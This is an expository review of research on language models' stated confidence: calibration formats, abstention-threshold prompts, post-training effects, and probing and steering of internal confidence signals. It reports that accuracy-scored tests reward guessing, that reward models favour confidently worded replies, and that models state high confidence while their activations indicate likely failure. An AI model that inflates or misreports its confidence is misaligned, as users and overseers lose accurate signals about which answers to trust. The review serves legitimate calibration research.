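| Form of the report | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
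|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with ranges | 0.104 | 0.277 | 0.738 | 0.696 |
| Words alone | 0.101 | 0.259 | 0.749 | 0.704 |
| Free probability | 0.157 | 0.335 | 0.775 | 0.719 |

Word scales worked about as well with ranges as without. Freely chosen probabilities were less well calibrated, but on average they were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so they may suit a user who only wants to know which answers to check first.

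Part of the difference in ECE may also come from the scoring. The top class is scored as 95%, while a model that states its own probability can say 100%. If an overconfident model always chose the highest value, this cap alone would lower its ECE by five points, which is nearly the whole difference in the table.

Asking for several candidate answers made calibration worse. Each of the four ordinary models gave four guesses and stated its confidence in each one, which is a step toward a full distribution. The researchers kept the most confident guess. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all eight combinations of model and question set.

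The length of a number scale matters too. Dai and Wang compared five scales, from 0–5 to 0–100, on the same questions. They used a measure from psychology called meta-d′:

meta-d′ = z(share of right answers with high confidence) − z(share of wrong answers with high confidence)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. If 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones get high confidence, meta-d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. Meta-d′ is 0 if right and wrong answers get high confidence equally often.

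All seven models scored highest with the 0–20 scale and lowest with the 0–5 scale. GPT-5.2 scored 1.92 with 0–20, 1.84 with 0–100 and 1.68 with 0–5. Starting the scale at 60 instead of 0 lowered GPT-5.2's score to 1.38, because its confidence reports stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. The models' habit of rounding probably contributes to these differences.

However, the measure may favor some scales. Dai and Wang count confidence as high when it is above 90% or 95% of the scale, so only a 5 counts on a 0–5 scale. The advantage of 0–20 over 0–100 is also modest and is in ranking, so it does not show that a shorter scale reduces overconfidence.

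### Long answers and their separate claims

A single confidence value is ambiguous for a long answer. "90%" could mean a 90% chance that everything in the answer is right, or that about 90% of it is right. Suppose a biography makes ten claims, each with a 90% chance of being right. On average, 90% of the claims will be right, but if the errors are independent, the chance that the whole biography is right is only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. A separate confidence for each claim removes the ambiguity and shows the reader which claims to check.

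Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, instead predict a quality score for the whole answer, with a 95% interval. Llama 3.2 11B wrote most of the answers, which include summaries, translations and code. In one approach, the model saw up to 16 scored examples and then estimated the score and interval directly. Its intervals contained the actual score about 44% of the time. In another, a statistical model learned to predict the score from the agreement among three sampled answers, and the best version's intervals contained the actual score about 79% of the time. Intervals based on stated confidence contained it less than 20% of the time, although Hsu and colleagues attribute much of the overconfidence to the type of statistical model.

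One of their scores, FActScore, is the share of individual claims in a biography that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical error in predicting it was 0.21 using word overlap among the samples, 0.25 using confidence stated along with the answer, and 0.32 using confidence requested afterwards, which was no better than the direct estimates. Agreement among samples was the best guide to how many claims were right, but it does not identify the wrong ones.

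### How measurement choices change the comparison

Which form of confidence looks better can depend on how the researcher measures it. Kim and Kang, who changed only the text before a fixed answer, also measured how this affected the comparison between stated confidence and token probability:

gap = ECE of stated confidence − ECE of token probability

The average size of this gap was 0.304 after a bare question. Switching to the prompt that had originally produced the answer shifted the gap by 0.287 on average, almost as much as its full size. For AUROC, the gap was 0.145 and the shift was 0.189.

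Whether ECE rises or falls depends largely on the model's accuracy. The switch raised the average token probability from about 15% to 73%, which is much closer to the accuracy of a model that gets 80% of questions right but further from that of one that gets 30% right. A researcher could therefore reach the opposite conclusion by choosing an easier question set.

Most of the shift came from instructions such as a request for only a short guess. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the reply changed little. Even switching between two prompts that did not mention confidence changed which signal had the lower ECE in 4 of 20 cases. A stricter rule for marking answers correct changed the gap by 0.181 with the bare question but by only 0.005 with the original prompt.

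Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is written. When Kim and Kang supplied correct trivia answers, the standard form of a name received 11 points more confidence than a listed alternative form. Across all question sets, a right answer received only 6 points more than a plausible wrong one.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, show that the usual scores can miss this weakness. In a simulation, they based the confidence in each answer only on the difficulty of the question. This produced an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though right and wrong answers to the same question received the same confidence. They recommend also testing whether confidence stays the same when only the wording changes, and whether it changes when the meaning of the answer does.

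In *I-CALM* (2026), the calibration of GPT-4o mini's stated confidence barely changed across four paraphrases of a prompt. But researchers cannot assume that wording will matter so little, so a claim that one format is better applies only to the prompts, questions and scoring rules tested. A fair comparison would fix the answers first, request confidence in each format separately, and report both ECE and AUROC. The comparison of words and free probabilities did not fix the answers first, but accuracy differed between formats by at most about two points. Cacioli's ten-category prompt eliminated most of the right answers, so that experiment cannot show whether categories or percentages work better.

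## Telling a model to answer only above a stated confidence

A user can tell a model to answer only if its probability of being correct exceeds a threshold t, and otherwise to abstain. The model then replies with an answer or "I don't know" instead of a confidence value. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose adding such instructions to the tests that developers use to compare models. They first made the proposal in a 2025 preprint.

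### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, and abstaining scores none, so guessing is better however small p is. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by accuracy will therefore tend to favor the one that guesses more.

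Of the ten widely used evaluations examined in "Why Language Models Hallucinate", only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gives little. Its ten-point scale assigns 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors. Humanity's Last Exam uses accuracy as its main score.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy, 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower score in the ordinary test came from declining questions rather than from knowing less.

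OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also explains why models produce false answers. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen too little evidence of a date can only guess. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong just after pretraining. According to the paper, a model can still avoid such errors by abstaining when it is uncertain.

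The incentive to guess follows from arithmetic, but its effect on real models is harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under both kinds of grading, so they cannot tell how much of today's guessing comes from accuracy scores.

### The threshold and the penalty

They propose deducting points for errors and stating the scoring in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. Exams for people have long used such penalties. Tests of language models have usually applied them only after the model answered, if at all, so the model could not take them into account.

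Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays above the threshold and abstaining pays below it.

With a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance, it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 on average, so it should answer. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%.

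A reward for abstaining creates the same incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.75, a model scores higher on average by abstaining when it has a 60% chance of being right and by answering when it has an 80% chance. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main test because it is easier to understand.

The stated threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer have to match. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that the 2025 preprint paired a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2. That penalty puts the break-even point at 2/3, so a model with a 70% chance of being right would gain 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 points on average by answering when it was told to abstain.

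### Four frontier models under a stated rule

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on the SimpleQA questions, first with no rule and then with confidence thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The scores below use the penalty scale, on which a model that abstains from every question scores 0. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, no rule | Wrong, no rule | Score at penalty 1, no rule | Score, 50% rule stated | Score, 75% rule stated | Score, 90% rule stated |
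|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At a penalty of 1, every model scored higher when the prompt named the 50% threshold. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At 75% and 90%, each would have scored higher by declining every question. Even Claude, which had the best score at the 90% threshold (−1.01), got at least 11% of all the questions wrong, since each error subtracted 9 points.

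The experiment mainly tested which kind of score would encourage developers to reduce errors. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. With no rule in the prompt, this check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points across the four models. The more reliable version would therefore rank lower on a leaderboard based on accuracy. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. The comparison is less direct at a penalty of zero, because the model was not supposed to abstain and instead picked the better of its two answers.

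Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence. A model could also get a negative score by accurately judging its chance of being right but failing to apply the threshold, so the score alone cannot distinguish between these two faults.

### What it takes to follow a threshold

To follow an instruction to answer only above a stated confidence, a model must treat abstaining as a possible reply, have a usable estimate of its probability of being correct, and compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon designed a study to separate these requirements. A high abstention rate shows only that the model meets the first.

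The main tests covered 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of post-training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule, which tells the model to abstain below the threshold and how much credit abstaining earns. Half the prompts also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Moon used 500 short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, a set whose subjects range from well known to obscure.

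The table gives the percentage of questions on which models abstained. The last two rows come from a wider group of models that Moon tested for comparison.

| Model | No line: no rule | 50% | 75% | 90% | With line: no rule | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
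| Tulu 3 8B, final | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At the 75% threshold, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should make a model abstain more often.

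A model that already abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more, but Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room, and their abstention rose by only about three points. A flat abstention rate could also be correct for a model that has less than 50% confidence in nearly all its answers. This might describe OLMo 3, which abstained on 483 of the 500 questions and got 32% of those 483 right when it had to answer them. If so, it would be following the rule but with poor confidence estimates, since some of its answers deserved much more than 50%.

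That defense does not apply to the prompts without the line. If a model's estimate of its chance of being right stays fixed, it cannot consistently decline a question at a 50% threshold and then answer it at 90%. Across five thresholds, the checkpoints contradicted themselves in this way on an average of 13.5% of questions, and OLMo 3's final version did so on 40.1%. Moon acknowledges that the threshold in the prompt might change the model's estimate, and the experiment cannot rule this out.

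The wording of the rule affected abstention far more than the threshold in it. At the same 75% threshold, average abstention was 24% when the prompt stated the rule as point penalties, 35% with one paraphrase and 10% with another. When the prompt gave no threshold and just told the model to say "I don't know" if it did not know, average abstention was 55%. The "I abstain" line both names a way to abstain and forbids any other text, and Moon cannot fully separate the two effects. Asking only for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%, so brevity is unlikely to be the cause.

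Counts of abstentions are uncertain because models often decline without using a standard phrase. Moon's main grader, another language model, agreed with hand-checked labels on 97.1% of a random sample. A program that looked for phrases such as "not sure" in the first sentence agreed on only 83.8%. Abstention does not rise with the threshold under either grading method.

### Supplying the probability

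Moon also removed the need for self-assessment by telling the model its chance of being right. The prompt showed a question and the model's own answer, gave the probability that the answer was correct (70%, for example), and added the rule to answer only above a stated confidence. The model then chose whether to give the answer or abstain.

Let G(c, t) be the model's probability of giving an answer when the prompt states a c% chance of being correct and a threshold t. Under a threshold of 50% a model should give an answer that has a 70% chance, and under a threshold of 90% it should withhold it. If the chance is 95%, it should give the answer under both. Moon therefore measured

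response to threshold = average of G(c, 0.5) − G(c, 0.9) for c = 60, 70, 80 and 85, minus the same average for c = 20, 40 and 95.

A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The measure gives low scores to models that respond gradually, and one with a gentle slope centered on the right thresholds could score only 0.22. The 12 checkpoints scored well below even that, averaging 0.037.

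The final version of OLMo 3 had a cutoff, the stated confidence at which it was as likely to answer as not, that rose from 55% to 68% when the threshold was raised from 50% to 90%. This was only a third as far as it should have risen. Tulu 3's cutoff fell when the threshold was raised.

In a version of the probe with no question, the average response was 0.182, and one Tulu 3 checkpoint reached 0.513. Some of the models can therefore partly apply a threshold to a bare number but hardly do so when the prompt includes their own answer. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 seem to have discounted the number they were given, since their own P(True), the probability they assign to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, affected their responses about as much. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the supplied number, so its weak response is better evidence that it failed to apply the rule.

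Models that did well on the probe did not always do well on real questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the probe and Phi-4 scored 0.31, but these are the models whose abstention barely changed in the table above.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

Software can apply the threshold instead of the model. In Moon's version, the model always answers, and a program reads P(True) for that answer. The program uses questions with known answers to convert this value into an estimated chance that the answer is correct, and releases the answer only if the estimate exceeds the threshold t. Raising t can then never increase the share of questions answered.

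On the same 500 questions, this program released 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. Models that had the "I abstain" line answered 7% to 9% at every threshold. On the scale where abstaining earns t, the program scored 0.067 points more per question at the 50% threshold, and it did better for all 12 checkpoints. The difference was 0.004 at 75%, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.006 at 90%. The advantage at 50% came mostly from answering more questions. When Moon compared the same number of answers from each method, P(True) did not clearly pick better ones.

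These results somewhat overstate how well the program works, because the questions used to fit the conversion came from the same two sets as the test questions. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA with a 75% threshold, the program released 29% of answers and scored lower than it would have by abstaining every time. It also scored 0.071 lower than the "I abstain" line. That means fewer than 75% of the released answers were right, so the same P(True) evidently corresponded to lower accuracy on PopQA than on TriviaQA. When Moon fitted the conversion on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the program abstained too often but still scored 0.104 higher than the line at the 50% threshold.

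An external threshold controls how many questions a system answers, but controlling how many of those answers are wrong also requires suitable calibration questions. Moon's attempts to train OLMo 3 to apply the rule itself only partly succeeded.

### Penalties of up to 100 points

Moon's main models are small, but larger ones can also fail to account for the penalty for an error. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, using a method called RiskEval. The prompt stated a penalty L for wrong answers, between 0.1 and 100 points, and left the model to decide when to answer. Answering breaks even when the probability of being correct is L/(1 + L), which is 9% for a penalty of 0.1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

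The models almost never abstained, even at a penalty of 100. Their stated confidence did not change with the penalty either, as it should not, because a penalty does not affect whether an answer is right. Telling the models to use this confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Overconfidence can account for some of this. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Flash stated 89% confidence on average. An answer with an 89% chance of being right is worth giving as long as the penalty is below 0.89/0.11, or about 8. At small penalties, a model that believed its stated confidence would answer almost everything too. The informative results are those for penalties of 10 or more:

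| Model on Humanity's Last Exam | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, threshold applied to stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

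Wang and colleagues adjust the scores for the size of the penalty, and a model that always abstains again scores 0. In about three quarters of cases, GPT-5-mini's choice to answer or abstain was inconsistent with its stated confidence. When a simple rule based on stated confidence made the choice instead, the scores of all ten models improved.

However, none of the ten reached zero. With penalties this high, the rule lets through only answers with at least 91% stated confidence, and too many of those were wrong. The models therefore did not act on the confidence they stated, and that confidence was also too high.

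Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may base its decisions on an internal estimate that differs from the confidence it states.

### Evidence that confidence does drive abstention

To look for such an estimate, Kumaran and colleagues turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and recorded each model's confidence before allowing it to abstain. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option for abstaining. In the prompt, they warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

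GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier token probability, rescaled to match its accuracy, predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than their difficulty or subject did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They measured the difference between its activity on questions where it strongly preferred answering over abstaining and its activity on questions where that preference was weak. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting the difference made it abstain more. Abstention ranged from 7.0% to 66.5% between the two extremes, compared with 28.2% without any change.

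Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers took token probability into account. Yet it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, from June 2026, also finds that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will commit to an answer than of whether the answer is right.

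In the last part of their study, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain below thresholds ranging from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it did not apply the number as given. The fitted threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. At 80% confidence this gives 46%, so GPT-4o would abstain half the time although its confidence was far above the threshold. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. With four options, even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so at that threshold it should never have abstained.

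With the original prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At a threshold of 100%, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions with 13 of them, and the researchers used the one with which it abstained on every question. They had also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when first given the option. Their results therefore show what some models can do with a suitable prompt, but are a poor guide to how often an untested prompt will work.

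### How far the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict disappears if we separate which answers a model withholds from whether it moves its cutoff when told to. A model could always decline the 30% of questions it is least sure about, whatever threshold the prompt states. Its confidence would then completely determine when it abstains, even though it ignores the instruction. Kumaran and colleagues' results from letting models choose freely whether to abstain, and from altering their internal activity, are therefore compatible with the flat abstention rates that Moon and Wang and colleagues found.

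Results for stated thresholds disagree. GPT-4o and the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' test abstained more as the threshold rose, but Moon's models did not. The difference is probably due partly to the models. When Moon put 200 SimpleQA questions to the final versions of the four small models, using the same wording as Kalai and colleagues, none abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%.

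Model size is a less convincing explanation for RiskEval, because large DeepSeek models behaved differently across studies. The version Kumaran and colleagues tested responded to stated thresholds, while the later version Wang and colleagues tested hardly responded to penalties. The prompts differed in ways that could matter. Kumaran and colleagues gave the threshold as a percentage and offered abstention as a numbered option, while Wang and colleagues gave only a penalty, from which the model had to work out the threshold. In *I-CALM*, as Moon summarizes it, models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. But Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with either form in a small check, so the choice between rewards and penalties may not fully explain the difference.

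Even the models that respond to a threshold apply it inaccurately, some abstaining too often and others too rarely. GPT-4o withheld answers that were well above the threshold, while the four frontier models gave so many wrong answers at thresholds of 75% and 90% that they would have scored better by always abstaining. A developer who sees abstention rise with the threshold still has to check whether the answers the model gives are right often enough and how many good answers it withholds.

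## Where the overstatement arises inside the model

Some researchers have compared models before and after post-training to test whether it causes overconfidence. Others have looked inside the models for the activity that produces the stated confidence number.

### Post-training and the chat format

Chatbot software wraps each conversation in a chat template, which marks every message as the user's or the assistant's. Models usually learn this template during post-training, so an ordinary before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the training with that of the template. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two effects by running six open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, in three versions: pretrained, post-trained without the template, and post-trained with it. The models answered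 questions from MMLU, an exam set with four options per question.

The researchers first read the token probabilities of the four options. Then they presented each option in turn as the answer and asked how likely it was to be right, using P(True), a percentage, or a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The table gives averages for the six models:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, P(True) | ECE, percentage | ECE, word scale |
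|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Post-trained, no template | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Post-trained, with template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Same, answer shown as the user's | – | – | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

With confidence measured by token probability, post-training added 0.131 to the ECE and the template added another 0.027. Post-training also accounted for most of the increase in error when the researchers asked the models for their confidence, and with P(True) the template reduced the error of three of the six models. However, the pretrained models already had an ECE of 0.393 when they stated percentages, and post-training increased it.

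The ECEs are high partly because three of every four options are wrong. A consistent model's ratings of the four options would add up to 100%. With the template, the actual totals averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the form of the request.

### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the usual setup, where the answer appears in the assistant's message, with a prompt that put the same answer in the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by an average of 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for the word scale. (The "up to 26%" in the paper's abstract refers to the word-scale average.) The difference varied widely between models. On the word scale, for example, it was 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 46 points for Qwen3 30B.

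GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. The open models also showed it when they rated a single answer without a list of options. Their average differences ranged from 8 to 20 points across school mathematics, factual questions and questions that invite misconceptions.

Models often agree too readily with users, which would push confidence in the opposite direction. The researchers suggest that an answer in the model's own message counts as evidence for itself, since the model would have written something else if another answer had seemed more likely. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports a related effect in seven models. They changed their answers more often, by 7.1 points on average, when the prompt attributed the same counterargument to their own earlier output.

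The two prompts differ in wording as well as in the position of the answer. One asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the word "your" may cause part of the difference in results. In the multiple-choice test, most of the supposed answers were options the model would not have chosen, so that test mainly shows the effect of labeling an answer as the model's own.

The bias suggests a simple fix, which is to present the model's answer as the user's and ask for confidence in a new request. This reduced ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 (last row of the table), and on the word scale ECE fell below that of the pretrained models. However, lowering confidence in everything would also reduce ECE here, because so many of the options are wrong. A plot of individual answers is more encouraging, since it shows a cluster of wrong answers that received up to 60% confidence as the model's own and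 almost none as the user's. Before relying on the fix, a developer should check that right answers keep their higher confidence.

### Rewards for confident wording

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on a reward model, which learns to predict which replies people prefer and then scores replies during training. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models give higher scores to replies that state high confidence. The researchers took pairs of better and worse replies and added a random confidence rating to each. When two replies differed only in this rating, the reward models consistently scored the one rated 7 to 10 out of 10 above the one rated 0 to 3, even when the reply was the worse one from its pair.

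A model can therefore earn a higher reward by raising its stated confidence without improving its answer. Leng and colleagues also tested two models on common-sense questions before and after preference training. Their confidence scores were spread out before training and concentrated near the top afterwards.

The effect on calibration was less consistent. Leng and colleagues describe ordinary preference training as harmful, but for Llama 3 8B it lowered ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons (six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning). Some of the improvement came from higher accuracy. On school mathematics with reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. A model that stated nearly 100% confidence both times would have had about the same ECE scores.

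The training prompts in that comparison did not ask for confidence, so the reward model had no confidence score to favor. In another version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for it, and ECE was higher than after ordinary preference training in 9 of the 12 comparisons. This is more direct evidence that a biased reward model can make a language model overconfident, although it comes from one small model. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" may also encourage overconfidence.

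### Reading accuracy from a model's activity

Training explains why a model might learn to state high numbers, but the model may still contain information about how likely it is to be right. At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. A linear probe uses them to estimate something about the model, such as its chance of answering correctly:

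estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples whose right value they know. The weights define a direction, and the estimate rises as the activations move along it.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model attempted each question 50 times. They trained one probe to predict the share of correct attempts from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. In pretrained Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's estimates correlated with accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt never mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

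To compare the directions w and v of the two probes, Miao and Ungar calculated their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (length of w × length of v)

The result is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they are opposite. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Changing activations along one of two orthogonal directions doesn't change the reading on the other. A model's activations can therefore indicate that it will probably fail while it states 90% confidence.

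A low cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, and two probes can use different weights to pick up much the same information. Miao and Ungar therefore removed from the activations the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power, so the two kinds of information were largely separate.

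Miao and Ungar conclude that these models contain information about how accurate they are but fail to report it. That may be too strong, because a probe can also identify hard questions by their subject or wording. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for factual recall, a baseline using only the prompt explains much of the signal that probes find in early layers. Probes also have an advantage because they are trained on known results, while a model's stated confidence is not corrected in this way.

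### Steering the stated confidence

A probe shows only that information is present. To find out whether a direction affects what the model writes, researchers can change the activations along it, which they call steering. Miao and Ungar asked for confidence under 11 prompts, some of which told the model to be extremely uncertain. For each question, they subtracted the average activations behind low ratings from those behind high ratings. The average difference across questions, rescaled to the typical size of the activations, gave a steering vector v, which they added as the model wrote its reply:

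new activations = old activations + α × v

A positive α should raise stated confidence and a negative one should lower it. For Mistral 7B on mathematics problems, average confidence was 65% without steering, 23% with α at −0.75 and 99% with α at 0.75. Steering vectors made from mathematics problems also worked on trivia and general knowledge, though only weakly in Qwen2.5. Vectors from pretrained models also worked on the post-trained versions, and in post-trained Llama 3.1 8B they lowered average confidence from 88% to as little as 11%.

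Miao and Ungar then used steering to correct individual confidence reports. For each question, they estimated the chance of success with the accuracy probe, then used a table of earlier results to choose the α that would produce that confidence on average. Steering reduced ECE on mathematics problems from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5.

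These improvements depend mainly on the accuracy probe, which estimated the right number before any steering. A program could show that estimate directly to the user, but the paper does not compare steering with this simpler method. Each steered confidence was also an average of 50 replies, so the procedure would take a lot of computation in practice.

### When the model evaluates its answer

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might evaluate each answer while writing it and retrieve the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence for the second possibility, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question and the model's answer, followed by a line break and a request for confidence. Because a language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, its activations at the line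 break can reflect the answer but not the coming request.

Steering at the line break changed the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. The researchers also copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Copying activations between two high-confidence questions had much less effect.

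To trace how the confidence estimate reaches the final colon, the researchers blocked the colon from drawing on particular earlier tokens. With a short prompt, blocking the line break changed the stated number in up to 21% of cases. Blocking the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than a control. This suggests that the model evaluates its answer early, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it at the colon. But blocking left most reports unchanged, so there are probably other routes, as Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge. Tests on Qwen2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small also pointed to the line break.

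The stored evaluation contains more than token probability. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Even with this extra information, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of the extra information may concern whether the model will stand by its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that activations just after the answer in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 mainly reflect whether the model will later commit to that answer, and only secondarily whether it is right.

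### Does reasoning interfere with the report?

Miao and Ungar report that solving a problem and rating confidence in the same reply interfere with each other, an effect they call reasoning contamination. They compared a prompt that asked only for confidence with a joint prompt that also asked for a solution. For each prompt, they found one direction in the model's activations that separates high from low confidence and another that separates high from low accuracy. The two directions partly aligned under the confidence-only prompt, with a cosine similarity of up to +0.26. Under the joint prompt, the similarity was negative in every layer and fell as low as −0.63. Steering the stated confidence under the joint prompt also made the answers less accurate.

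Miao and Ungar suggest that the model confuses signs of effort with signs of success, which would raise its confidence on the hardest problems. The joint prompt asks for the confidence before the solution, and the researchers took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The change must therefore come from the prompt, perhaps from the added instruction to solve the problem, rather than from the reasoning itself. The finding therefore need not conflict with the evidence that reasoning models report confidence better than chat models.

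In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, by contrast, the models stated their confidence after reasoning, and their calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before reasoning should be an estimate of whether the model is likely to solve the problem, while confidence stated afterwards should be an estimate of whether its particular answer is right. A model that reports its confidence before answering also cannot use the evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues found just after the answer.

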